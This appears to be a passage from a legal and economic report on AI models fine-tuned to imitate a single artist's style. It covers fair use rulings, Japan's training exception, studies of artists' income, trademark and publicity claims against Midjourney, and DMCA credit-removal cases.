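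Edward Lee's *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025) argues that counting harm from new, non-infringing works is unconstitutional when their only connection to the training works is a shared genre. The Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in their own writings, and Lee thinks this does not extend to protecting them from other people's writings. At a Senate hearing in July 2025, Lee (2025) also called Chhabria's discussion of dilution in *Kadrey* dicta, meaning remarks that were not needed to decide the case and are not binding. In its statement, the Justice Department criticizes the same discussion, calling the analysis "deeply flawed", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026).

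In Authors Guild v. Google (2015), a federal appeals court in New York let Google scan millions of books and show short extracts in search results. The court gave the example of a student who finds the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio in an extract and might then not buy the book. The author would lose that sale because of a fact, which copyright doesn't protect. The same reasoning applies to sales lost because of an idea or an unprotected style.

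But the reply overstates the effect of refusing fair use, which would not give Mengert control over her style because it only affects people who copied her pictures. An illustrator who learns to paint like her by looking at her portfolio makes no copies that need a fair use defense. Bruni similarly argues that Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren hides the fact that training involves reproducing the works. A fine-tuner has already made copies that the owner has a right to stop, and the question is whether to excuse him.

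That weakens the reply but does not defeat it, because Google had also copied whole books and the court still ignored sales lost to readers who needed only a fact. The Ross decision is better authority for an artist. Ross's users received passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, so the answers they saw contained nothing that belonged to Thomson Reuters. Judge Bibas still counted the effect on Westlaw's market and on a possible market for training data. The comparison has limits, because Ross wanted to replace the product it had copied from, and few fine-tuners want to replace an existing illustration.

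The fair use test in Section 107 includes the effect on the market for "the copyrighted work", but a commission pays for a picture that does not exist yet. Suppose an illustrator earns $50,000 a year from commissions and $10,000 from licensing pictures she has already made, and a single-artist model costs her a fifth of both. She loses $12,000, but only $2,000 of that is clearly a loss in the market for the pictures the fine-tuner copied. She could argue that some of the lost commissions were for adaptations, such as a sequel with the same characters, which belong to the market for the originals. The other lost commissions are closer to lost employment than to lost sales.

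Even if the judge accepts the dilution theory, it would cover only part of a working illustrator's loss, though more of the loss of a painter who sells prints of old work. The objection that the artist is trying to own a style is probably right about most lost commissions but wrong about the claim as a whole, because the artist could still claim for lost licences and near-copies.

Another ruling may come soon in Concord v. Anthropic, where music publishers are suing over Claude's training on the lyrics to 499 songs. In their motion, summarised in PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers argue that Anthropic trained Claude to answer requests for lyrics, and that machine-written lyrics now flood streaming services and dilute the market for human songs. They say Bartz and Kadrey do not apply because the plaintiffs in those cases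 showed no infringing output. Anthropic answers that it used the lyrics, along with billions of other works, for a transformative purpose, according to MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026).

Judge Eumi Lee heard the arguments on 21 October 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to Anthropic's defence and thought that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a second hearing on 30 October she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output at issue. She had not ruled by then. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026) reports that the New York litigation against OpenAI was also heading towards a decision without trial when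 the Justice Department filed its statement.

A win for the publishers on dilution would help artists, but they have an advantage over illustrators. A language model can reproduce a song's words exactly, so the publishers can show the judge infringing outputs, whereas most pictures from a single-artist model are new compositions.

### Japan's test

Japan has addressed the copying of one creator's works more specifically than the United States has. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets people use a work as long as the purpose is not to enjoy, or let others enjoy, the thoughts or sentiments it expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example and covers companies as well as researchers. It does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. The European Union also has written exceptions for training, though rightsholders can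 opt out of the one for commercial use.

Training a base model normally fits the Japanese exception, because a developer who copies millions of pictures to extract statistical patterns is not looking at them for enjoyment. In March 2024 a government advisory committee approved guidance on how the exception applies to AI, which the Agency for Cultural Affairs then summarised in English as *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024). The guidance does not bind courts. In July 2024 the Agency added a checklist of practical steps based on the guidance for developers, users and rightsholders.

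The guidance says that someone who does additional training to make a model output the creative expression of the training works has an enjoyment purpose as well as an analytical one, so the exception does not apply and they need permission. The guidance specifically addresses additional training on a small set of works by one creator. If the works share only a style, which is an idea, training to reproduce that style does not by itself show an enjoyment purpose. If they also share creative expression and the trainer aims to reproduce it, the copying falls outside the exception.

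If a model very frequently produces pictures that share creative expression with its training works, a Japanese court may infer that the trainer copied those works for an enjoyment purpose. A fine-tuner who lets a model overfit therefore risks losing the exception for the training copies, as well as facing a claim over the outputs.

The committee also considered whether competition could count as unreasonable prejudice. Its main view was that an owner's general fear of losing business to large numbers of pictures in a similar style is not enough, because copyright does not protect style. Some members thought competition could be enough when AI output replaces demand for a particular creator's works. Much the same disagreement began between Alsup and Chhabria a year later.

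Under the Japanese approach, a court would have to ask what the 32 illustrations have in common beyond being by one artist. If they share only soft brushwork and warm colour, the training would probably be lawful. If several show the same character with the same face and costume, and Kalu wanted the model to draw that character, he would have needed permission from whoever owns the copyright in those pictures, which may well be one of Mengert's clients.

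## What is known about the effect on artists' income

A judge willing to count lost income still needs evidence of it. Researchers have measured how AI images in general affect artists, with mixed results, and have tested how well a model can imitate one artist. But no one appears to have published a measurement of how an artist's income changes after someone releases a model of her style.

### How a single-artist model could cost an artist money

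Illustrators' standard contract licenses a picture to the client for a particular use, period and territory, as Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2025) explain in *Copying style, Extracting value*. A client who wants ten more pictures in the same style has to pay the illustrator again. With a single-artist model, that client can generate them instead, and so can one who has never hired her. She may also lose fees for the reuse of old pictures if clients can generate suitable new ones in her style. Clients who still hire her can cite the model as a reason to offer less.

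Imitations could also hurt an artist's reputation. According to *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023), 41 percent of a large sample of Stable Diffusion prompts named the Polish painter Greg Rutkowski, and generated pictures labeled with his name were overshadowing his own work in search results. Those users needed only a base model. A model trained on one artist's pictures could do the same to someone less famous, and an art director searching for her portfolio might find imitations instead.

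Clients can stop hiring illustrators even if no one imitates a particular artist. A café owner who wants a cheerful fox for a menu can generate one with a base model without ever thinking of the illustrator Hollie Mengert. A model trained on Mengert's work adds to the harm only if the client wants her style, cannot get it from a base model, and would otherwise have paid her.

Suppose an illustrator's commissions fall from 40 a year to 28 after someone publishes a model of her style, while commissions for similar illustrators whom nobody has imitated fall from 40 to 31. AI images in general, or something else that affects the whole trade, probably caused nine of her twelve lost commissions, and the model caused the other three. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. Several studies of art markets use it to measure the effect of AI images in general, rather than the effect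 of models that imitate one artist.

### Why style matters to an illustrator

Magazines, advertising agencies and branding studios hire freelance illustrators for their style, which distinguishes them from many competitors. Studios were copying these styles long before image models existed. Porquet and colleagues describe studios that collect pictures from the internet without recording who made them, then have salaried employees imitate a freelancer's style for a fraction of the freelancer's fee.

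To find out what illustrators thought of AI copies, researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the work of four professionals in New York, with their consent. They trained a separate LoRA for each illustrator on 30 images from that person's online portfolio. The illustrators were 29 to 33 years old and had 8 to 11 years of professional experience. Each spent two to three hours generating pictures and discussing them, then judged the other participants' models.

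None of the illustrators worried about being replaced. They thought the models had reproduced their colours, textures and shading, but only in parts. One liked a texture but couldn't tell whether it was meant for grass or rocks, which she would draw differently. They also considered the choice of subject part of their style, so a zoo in her style made little sense to an illustrator who never draws animals.

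The illustrators were more impressed by the model's copies of one another's work than by the copies of their own. One illustrator, who did not know a colleague's work well, was shaken by how closely the model had captured the colleague's brushwork, but the colleague thought her brushwork was missing. This matters for income because the client decides whether a copy is good enough, and most clients know an illustrator's work less well than she does. One participant said clients had already begun "prompting me like an AI", with requests such as 30 images in two weeks plus animation.

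The study included no interviews with clients, and its four participants are too few to represent a profession. Three other people declined to take part, two of them because seeing a machine reproduce their life's work would have been too confronting. The base model was also old, dating from 2022.

Another small study supports the idea that outsiders are easier to satisfy. In *Reproduction of Artist's Unique Visual Style*, Vēliņa (2026) had students at the Art Academy of Latvia train LoRAs on their own illustrations, then showed 104 people pairs of pictures, one by a student and one from that student's model. The viewers picked out the generated picture 54.9 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. But they were not buying anything, and they judged only which picture was generated.

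### The experiment with writers

The strongest experiment on imitating one person's style concerns prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three language models from 2024 got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a detailed description of what the new passage should contain. The 28 writers, as expert readers who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which.

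The results are odds ratios, where 1 means that readers chose machine and human passages equally often. If machine passages win 74 of every 100 comparisons, their odds of winning are 74/26, or 2.85. The odds for the human passages are 26/74, or 0.35, so the ratio is about 8.

When the models had only the instructions, the experts chose the machine's passage as more faithful to the author's style about 29 percent of the time (odds ratio 0.16). General readers had no clear preference on style (odds ratio 1.06) but thought the machine's passages were better written (1.82).

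The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors. The experts' odds ratio for style rose to 8.16, with the models chosen about 74 percent of the time, and the general readers' rose to 16.65, with the models chosen 80 percent of the time. Both groups also thought the fine-tuned models wrote better than the human imitators, though the experts by a smaller margin (58 percent). On style, 29 of the 30 models beat the humans. Models trained on authors with fewer books did about as well as the rest, so having published little did not protect an author from imitation.

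Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. The writers in the study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, although turning the raw text into a publishable book would take a lot of extra work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of the writers for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* and found that many had lost confidence in their own judgement and saw AI as a threat to their livelihoods.

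Fine-tuning probably has the same advantage over prompting for images. In the study by Ren and colleagues, crowdworkers also preferred images from adapters trained on one painter's work to images made by prompting with the painter's name. Fine-tuning an image model is even cheaper.

The comparison with human competitors is harder to apply to illustration. Both sides in the experiment had been told what the passage should contain, so readers mostly judged how well it was written. An illustrator usually has to work out from a loose brief what to draw, and the New York illustrators thought their models were poor at combining subject and style. Clients also ask for corrections, while the readers only chose between two finished passages.

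Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a blind test and did not study disclosure, so their results may not hold when buyers know a work is AI-generated. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes research in which listeners preferred AI-generated songs until they learned where the songs came from. An art director knows whether she is hiring an artist or generating a picture, though her readers may not. Chakrabarty and colleagues also point out that buyers might choose AI work anyway if the price is low enough.

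### AI-generated books on Amazon

In a later study of actual sales, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 14,419 genre novels self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each through an AI detector and matched it to daily sales records. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated made up 20 percent of the titles but earned 11.3 percent of the revenue.

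Over the period, the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. But the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so the count started near zero and would have grown steeply even if authors had published at a constant rate. Older books also tend to sell less, which lowers average revenue per book as the sample ages.

A better comparison in the same study counts each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. By that measure, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres, even among books with no detected AI text. It rose 35 percent in the eighth, a group that includes fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common.

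This is the best evidence so far for the theory of market dilution, but it shows only an association on one platform, and genres differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. The study also did not examine whether any book imitated a particular author. It predicts similar effects in music and stock images, where cheap new works compete for limited attention. This reasoning applies less well to commissioned illustration, because a client hires someone for a job rather than choosing from a ranked list of finished products.

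### Freelance work and commissions

Studies of freelance platforms have reached different conclusions about how generative AI affects image work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises two that found harm. Demirci and colleagues found a 17 percent drop in job postings for image creation after generative AI arrived. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in artistic occupations, including those with high ratings, lost work and earnings after the release of image models. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) notes suggestive evidence from this research that experienced, top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to AI were hurt most.

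*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) compared image-related work with other freelance work and found no clear effect after the release of either the first public image model or ChatGPT. It attributed this to image models not yet being capable enough to affect a wide range of jobs, an explanation that may no longer hold.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork. Art and illustration made up 1.10 percent of Upwork's job posts in the first half of 2026, down 0.14 percentage points from a year earlier, a fall of about 11 percent in the category's share. Over the same period, the share for video and animation rose by 1.38 points to almost 10 percent. These are shares of all posts, so they do not show whether the number of illustration jobs fell. Art and illustration also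 accounted for 5.9 percent of the ChatGPT conversations in the paper's sample, but many of those users would never have hired an illustrator.

Freelancers often report losing work to AI. In interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), seven of the 11 in design and media said AI was replacing work, although ten of the 11 used it. One designer said AI took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days.

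The closest thing to a test of a specialised style model is a study of orders on a Chinese commission platform. In October 2022, hackers leaked the model behind NovelAI, a subscription service that generated only anime-style pictures. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses 197,068 orders from the platform to compare anime character paintings with wallpaper, a category the leaked model did not affect. It reports that average prices fell 64 percent, orders rose 121 percent and revenue rose 56 percent.

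The reported changes in prices, orders and revenue cannot all be ordinary percentages, because 121 percent more orders at 64 percent lower prices would reduce revenue by about 20 percent rather than increase it. The figures are consistent if they are changes in logarithms, which regressions often produce. In that case, prices fell by about 47 percent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 percent.

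Artists who had joined the platform before the leak won 97 percent of the orders after it, so newcomers with AI tools did not displace them. The growth came mostly from cheap personal orders, while commercial orders stayed fairly stable. This is evidence against the view that a style model destroys the market for the style. However, an artist who has to fill three times as many orders at half the price is better off only if each order takes much less time. The data end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak. The figures also cover a whole genre, so total revenue could have risen even if individual artists lost heavily.

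### Stock images and art sites

AI images clearly compete with human ones on stock-image sites, where businesses license ready-made pictures. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a large site that began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022. The site kept AI images out of some categories because of legal concerns about brand names, and those categories served as a comparison group.

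In the categories that allowed AI, total image sales rose 39 percent, but sales of images made without AI fell substantially. The number of active producers who did not use AI fell by about 23 percent. The smallest, most specialised categories shifted almost completely to AI production, but they were defined by subject keywords, so this is not direct evidence about artists with a distinctive style. The site also charges one price for every picture, so the study cannot show what happens when artists can charge more because of their name.

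DeviantArt, an online gallery where artists also find commissions and employers, launched its own image generator in November 2022 and at first included members' work in the training data by default. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared digital artists on the site who did not use AI with makers of crafts such as jewellery and dolls. The digital artists posted 21 percent fewer works after the launch. They did not post less on Instagram, which suggests they were producing as much as before and keeping more of it off DeviantArt.

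Lin found no evidence that AI pictures drew viewers away from these artists. But keeping work off the site to avoid imitation could cost artists money, because some earn thousands of dollars a month there and games companies use it for recruiting. An artist who fears a single-artist model faces the same trade-off, because the pictures that bring in clients can also be used to train the model.

### What artists earn and what they report

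National earnings figures show less damage than artists report. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) compares American artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to AI, finding little sign of lower earnings through 2023 and mixed results for employment. But it measures exposure to language models, so it is a poor guide to the effect on illustrators, who compete with image models.

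For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They checked that respondents were professionals, mostly by asking for evidence such as a portfolio. Fifty-four percent said AI had reduced their income, while 43 percent were neutral. Ninety percent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 80 percent felt they were competing with it.

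The survey probably overstates the typical loss. One of the researchers, a professional illustrator, recruited many of the participants through social networks, and the invitation said the survey was about the effects of AI. Ninety-nine percent of respondents disliked the technology, and the researchers warn that people with strong negative views may have been more likely to answer. Still, an artist who has lost a client to AI may be right about the reason, even though national statistics would never show it.

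### Separating the two kinds of harm

None of these studies isolates the effect of single-artist models. The platform studies treat the arrival of AI images as one event that affects everyone in a category. The survey results do not separate artists who have been imitated from those who lost work to generic images. The experiment with writers isolates the effect of training on one author, but it measured readers' preferences, not earnings.

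A researcher could get better evidence by comparing artists' commissions before and after someone uploads a model of their style, with similar artists whom nobody has imitated as a control group. Many style LoRAs are public, with an upload date and sometimes the artist's name, as Kalu's model had. The main difficulty is that people tend to imitate artists who are becoming popular, so rising demand could hide lost commissions. Artists also rarely publish their accounts, and a client who trains a private model leaves no public record.

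Until someone does this, the size of the added harm can only be inferred. It may have grown since 2022. Su and colleagues found that some newer base models barely respond to artists' names, which leaves more for fine-tuning to add.

### Income from licensing or training a style model

An artist could also license her style or train a model herself, and some evidence suggests that buyers would value the result. In *Generative AI and Artists*, Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023) generated 50,000 pairs of images with Stable Diffusion, adding "in the style of" and an artist's name to the prompt for one image in each pair. A program trained on people's choices predicted that viewers would prefer the image made with the artist's name, but only by about 51 percent to 49.

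The researchers also asked 200 people to choose between T-shirt designs at different prices. People would pay more for some artists' styles than others, and the most for Alphonse Mucha's. In a further experiment, people would pay considerably more when the artist received a royalty. The purchases were imaginary, and most of the artists in the first experiment were famous and dead. The results show that a royalty could help sell a product, but not that companies would pay one to a working illustrator.

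The evidence on artists who train their own models concerns creative work more than income. Some of Vēliņa's students found that training a model helped them understand their own style, while others were frustrated when the model missed nuances of that style. She did not measure earnings. One of the New York illustrators thought her model would be little use because it could only repeat what she had already done, while her style changed with each new commission.

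On DeviantArt, established artists who adopted AI published 55 to 60 percent more work, but Lin did not report whether they earned more. An illustrator surveyed by Jiang and colleagues said that many of her clients chose her partly because she did not use AI.

Licences are also hard to price. If anyone can train a model on an artist's portfolio for a few dollars, a client has little reason to pay her much for permission unless it fears a lawsuit or wants her help. She would want a fee large enough to replace all the commissions the client might no longer need. If 30 pictures would have earned her $500 each, the licence would have to bring in $15,000 for her to break even, ignoring the time she saves. A royalty on each picture would share the risk of lost commissions, but she would have to rely on the client to report how many pictures it made. If she drew the training pictures under a work-for-hire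 contract, the client already owns the copyright and would not need a licence from her.

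## The artist's name in captions, prompts and advertising

An artist's name may appear on a model of her style even if she earns nothing from it, as Mengert's did. The name can also appear in the captions a model trains on, in the prompts users type, and in the product's title or advertising. Copyright does not protect the name in any of these places, because a name is too short to count as a work. Other laws cover some uses of names, and an artist can sometimes rely on them when she has no claim over her style.

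### What the name does in a model

An artist's name can prompt a base model to imitate her style because the training captions paired the name with her pictures. Sarah Andersen, who draws the comic *Sarah's Scribbles*, tried her name in Stable Diffusion in 2022. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, the results were imperfect but had the signature elements of her comics. She wrote in the New York Times, "I see a monster forming." She and other artists sued several image-model companies in January 2023.

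A model trained on one artist's pictures can respond to any invented word instead of the artist's name. A company that blocks artists' names therefore limits name prompting on its own service but does not stop someone from fine-tuning a downloaded model at home. A name filter also misses a user who uploads one of the artist's pictures as a reference without typing a name.

Name filters are unreliable even for base models. A filter has to recognise variants of a name, such as the bare surname in most captions of Mossa's pictures. Users can also describe the style instead of naming the artist. They could, for example, use the description in Andersen's lawsuit, where her lawyers called her work simple, cartoony and often strictly black and white, and said her best-known comic features a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt.

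Developers can take artists' names out of the training captions, which may be one reason some newer models barely respond to them. An artist's pictures still help train the model, but users can't get her style by typing her name.

### The name as evidence of copying

A name in a prompt or a model's title can help an artist prove that someone worked from her pictures. Kalu made "holliemengert artstyle" the phrase that produced Mengert's style, so he could hardly have denied using her illustrations. The name also helps show why he copied them, which matters for fair use and for the purpose test in Japanese law.

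In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (Northern District of California, 2024), artists used their names in a similar way against the developers of base models. Users had typed the artists' names and generated images resembling their work. Judge William Orrick accepted that these images made it plausible that the companies had trained on that work, but he did not treat them as proof of infringement.

The artist's name is much weaker evidence of substantial similarity, because a user who types "in the style of Sarah Andersen" is asking for her style, which most courts would allow others to imitate.

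### The claims against Midjourney

The artists' case over names concerns Midjourney, which sells access to its image generator. Its chief executive, David Holz, posted a link to a spreadsheet of about 4,700 artists' names on Discord, the chat platform where people used the generator. He called it "our style list" and promoted it as a guide to the styles the product could produce. Five artists on the list, Andersen, Gerald Brom, Julia Kaye, Karla Ortiz and Grzegorz Rutkowski, sued under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. They also complained that Midjourney's public "showcase" included images that users had made using the artists' names.

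Their first claim is false endorsement, meaning that Midjourney used their names in a way likely to make buyers think the artists had approved the product. Midjourney replied that nothing on the list was false, because the generator recognised those artists' work and a list of styles does not imply that the artists agreed to be on it. Midjourney also pointed to another message in which Holz said the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering", the fantasy card game.

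Orrick refused to consider that message in August 2024 because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. He thought the showcase supported the claim even if the list alone did not. He left the question of whether a reasonably careful customer would be misled until both sides had evidence.

Midjourney's better argument may be that it used the names truthfully. In Smith v. Chanel (1968), the Ninth Circuit let a perfume seller advertise his product as equivalent to Chanel's, because a rival may truthfully name the product he is copying. "Makes pictures like Karla Ortiz's" could be the same kind of statement. Orrick treated that case as different because nobody there had alleged confusion about who sponsored the perfume. He also left open a free speech defence, which protects the use of a name in an expressive work unless the use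 has no artistic relevance or explicitly misleads people. He was not sure that promoting a commercial image generator counts as expression.

The artists also claim that the generator's images copy their trade dress. Their complaint describes each artist's look in a sentence or two. Kaye's, for instance, is three-panel black-and-white comics about moments in her life, loosely inked with a thin pen. Midjourney called the descriptions too broad and accused the artists of seeking a monopoly on common techniques. Orrick agreed that nobody could own "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings". But he let the claim proceed because the artists had combined these descriptions with sample images, the use of their names, and allegations about CLIP, a program that scores how well a picture matches a text. They alleged that CLIP worked as a database of each artist's trade dress, and that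 Midjourney controlled its users' imitations by including CLIP and promoting artists' names as prompts.

That allegation will be hard to prove because CLIP, a neural network trained on captioned pictures, does not keep a file of each artist's characteristics. The artists must also show that buyers associate the look with one source. Orrick acknowledged a leading trademark treatise's statement that courts have "almost uniformly said no" when asked whether trademark law protects an artist's style. But he thought those cases did not readily fit Midjourney's alleged conduct, and he put off the question until he had a full record.

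Judge Orrick's order shows that the artists stated a possible claim, not that Midjourney broke the law. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) lists the Lanham Act claims as still pending, with a hearing due in September 2027.

The false endorsement claim does not depend on how a company trained its model. According to Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a summary of a discovery ruling, the court treated the training data as irrelevant to that claim and thought the trade dress claim required a comparison with outputs only. The difference between base models and single-artist models therefore matters much less for these claims than for fair use. Mengert might have a false endorsement claim against someone who put her name on a model trained entirely on another illustrator's pictures, but she would have none against someone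 who trained a model on her pictures and gave it a neutral title.

Kalu's model fell between those cases. His original use of her name could have led people to think she had approved the model, and the Lanham Act could still have applied although he gave the model away. But the new title and the note that she was not affiliated with the model made confusion much less likely, even though her name remained in the prompt.

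An artist probably cannot use the Lanham Act to demand credit. In Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003), the Supreme Court held that the Act's ban on misstating the origin of goods concerns who made the physical goods, not who created the ideas or expression in them.

Trademark law may also apply to marks that appear inside a generated picture. Getty Images, the photo agency, is suing Stability AI in California over images that contain garbled versions of its trademark. In April 2026 a judge dismissed one of the seven counts and let the others proceed (Weld, 2026, *Judge Lets Getty's TM Claims Against Stability AI Proceed*). An illustrator whose signature reappeared in a model's output could try a similar argument, but Getty has a registered, widely known mark and most illustrators do not.

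### The right to control one's name

Californians also have a right of publicity under section 3344 of the state's Civil Code. It forbids knowingly using a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness, without consent, on or in products or to advertise them. The person does not have to show that anybody was confused, so a disclaimer like Kalu's would not be a complete defense.

Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* records that Andersen, Ortiz and a third artist, Kelly McKernan, made right of publicity claims in their original complaint. Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023) reports that Orrick dismissed those claims that October. He let the artists add facts showing how each company had violated their rights, but they replaced the publicity claims with the Lanham Act claims against Midjourney.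 He therefore never decided whether selling a generator that responds to an artist's name violates her right of publicity.

The claim would be easier to make against someone who sells a LoRA called "Hollie Mengert Style". Her name would be on the product and would attract customers, so she would not need Yi's argument that an artist's style is itself part of her identity. The seller could reply that he used the name only to describe what the file does, or that the free speech protection for expressive works covers him. The claim would be weak against a private user who typed her name into a prompt and posted the result without mentioning her, because he did not use her name on a product or in an advertisement.

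Federal copyright law also overrides state claims like this if the rights they assert are equivalent to copyright. In 2024 Orrick dismissed the artists' claim for unjust enrichment on that ground. They had argued in their briefs that the companies profited from their reputations and "artistic personas", but their complaint tied the claim to the use of their works. He let them try once more with a theory that fell outside copyright. An artist who sues over the use of a name, rather than the use of pictures, has a better chance of avoiding this problem.

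In a July 2024 report, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a new federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, meaning realistic AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance, but did not recommend extending it to artistic style. The Office took artists' concerns seriously but thought artists already had some protection under copyright, trademark and publicity law. It also noted that training on an artist's own works to imitate her style could sometimes support an infringement claim.

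Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also from 2024, has the same gap. It protects a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness, and makes people liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. A single-artist model produces pictures in the artist's style, not pictures of her, so distributing it probably would not violate the Act, though the seller's use of her name might.

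### False attribution outside the United States

Many countries give authors moral rights, which protect their connection to their work and usually stay with them after they sell the copyright. In the United Kingdom, section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives a person the right not to have a work falsely attributed to her as its author. She doesn't need to own any copyright to have this right, which would help an illustrator whose clients own the copyright in most of her pictures.

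The politician and diarist Alan Clark relied on his right not to be falsely named as an author in a 1998 case against the Evening Standard, over spoof diaries that ran under his name and photograph. The articles named the journalist who wrote them, but the judge found that many readers would still have been misled. A disclaimer therefore protects an imitator only if people notice it.

If someone posts a generated picture as a new work by Mengert, an English court could treat that as false attribution. Labelling it "in the style of Hollie Mengert" would usually be safe, since the phrase implies that she did not make it. But people often drop captions when they repost pictures, so an honestly labelled picture may later circulate as hers. The person who reposted it with her name as the author would then be the one at risk.

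The US equivalent, in the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, lets an artist stop the use of her name on a work of visual art she did not create, but it covers only originals and signed, numbered editions of up to 200 copies. An ordinary image file would not qualify.

### Removing an artist's credit

Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act is the closest US law comes to a general right to credit online. It covers "copyright management information", such as the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms attached to a work. It bars people from intentionally removing that information, or distributing copies knowing it has been removed, if they know or should know that this will help someone infringe or hide an infringement. Courts can award $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, which could add up quickly over a training set.

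Artists and programmers have tried to apply section 1202 to a model's output and to the preparation of its training data. The claims about output have had little success. The *Andersen* plaintiffs alleged that training stripped signatures, watermarks and captions from their pictures. Orrick dismissed the claim permanently in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not alleged that any generated image was identical to one of their works. He noted that a federal court in Texas had rejected the requirement that copies be identical.

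The programmers who sued over GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding tool, had stronger facts. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word but left out the credit their licences required. They lost in the Ninth Circuit on 16 September 2026 (*Doe v. GitHub, Inc*). Judge Eric Miller wrote that Copilot creates new works "that never contained that information", rather than removing the information from a copy of an existing work.

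CCIA, a technology industry group, had filed a brief on the winning side, and its *Doe v. Github* (2026) welcomed the decision. It acknowledged, however, that a close resemblance between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the credit, and that the decision is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also supported the defendants and warned that the programmers' reading would create "a freestanding right of attribution". Many illustrators would probably like such a right, but the foundation feared that it would expose people to liability for making new works that merely resemble old ones.

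Under the ruling, a single-artist model's imitation of Mengert's style does not violate section 1202 just because it lacks her signature. The Ninth Circuit did not consider whether removing credit while preparing the training data can violate the section, because the programmers had failed to preserve that argument.

A case about 3D art had raised that question the month before. Austin Beaulier published his 3D models on Sketchfab, a model-sharing site, under licences that set conditions such as giving credit, and he tagged them "NoAI" to mark them as off limits for training. He alleged that Meta downloaded the models and converted them into a format for training AI, which removed the tag and his credit. MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026) reports that Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in August 2026.

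According to Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the judge accepted that the tag and the other data counted as copyright management information, that Meta had removed them, and that it had reason to know it was doing so. But Beaulier's removal claim failed because he had not alleged that the removal was intentional. Meta converted every file in the same way to make it usable, and losing the credit was a side effect, much as a website might crop a credit out of a photograph when it makes a thumbnail. His other claim failed because Meta used the altered files only internally, which is not distribution. The judge allowed him to amend the complaint.

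This reasoning favours developers who process millions of files automatically, but it could work against someone who prepares 32 pictures by hand. If every picture in a small set has a signature in the corner, the network will tend to learn the signature along with the style. A careful fine-tuner therefore has a reason to crop or paint out the signature, and that would be a deliberate removal of the artist's credit. This is one of the few ways in which the maker of a single-artist model may be more exposed than the developer of a base model simply because of how the images were prepared.

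The artist would still have to connect the removal to an infringement. Sookman (2025) reports that Judge Chhabria dismissed a similar claim against Meta in Kadrey in June 2025 because he had already found that the training was fair use. If a court excused a fine-tuner's copying as fair use, the claim over the signature would probably fail too. If it did not, an illustrator whose client owns the copyright might still have a remedy of her own, because section 1202 lets "any person injured" sue.

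Protecting an artist's name conflicts with preserving her credit. A developer who deletes artists' names from captions to stop users from prompting with them is deliberately removing information that identifies the author. The developer could answer that the purpose was to prevent imitation, not to hide infringement, but an artist trying to find out whether a company used her work would have less evidence. Kalu faced a small version of this problem when Mengert objected to his using her name as a credit.

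### Company rules on living artists

Some companies do more than the law requires. OpenAI has refused requests for images in the style of a living artist since it released DALL-E 3 in 2023. It kept that rule for the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*.

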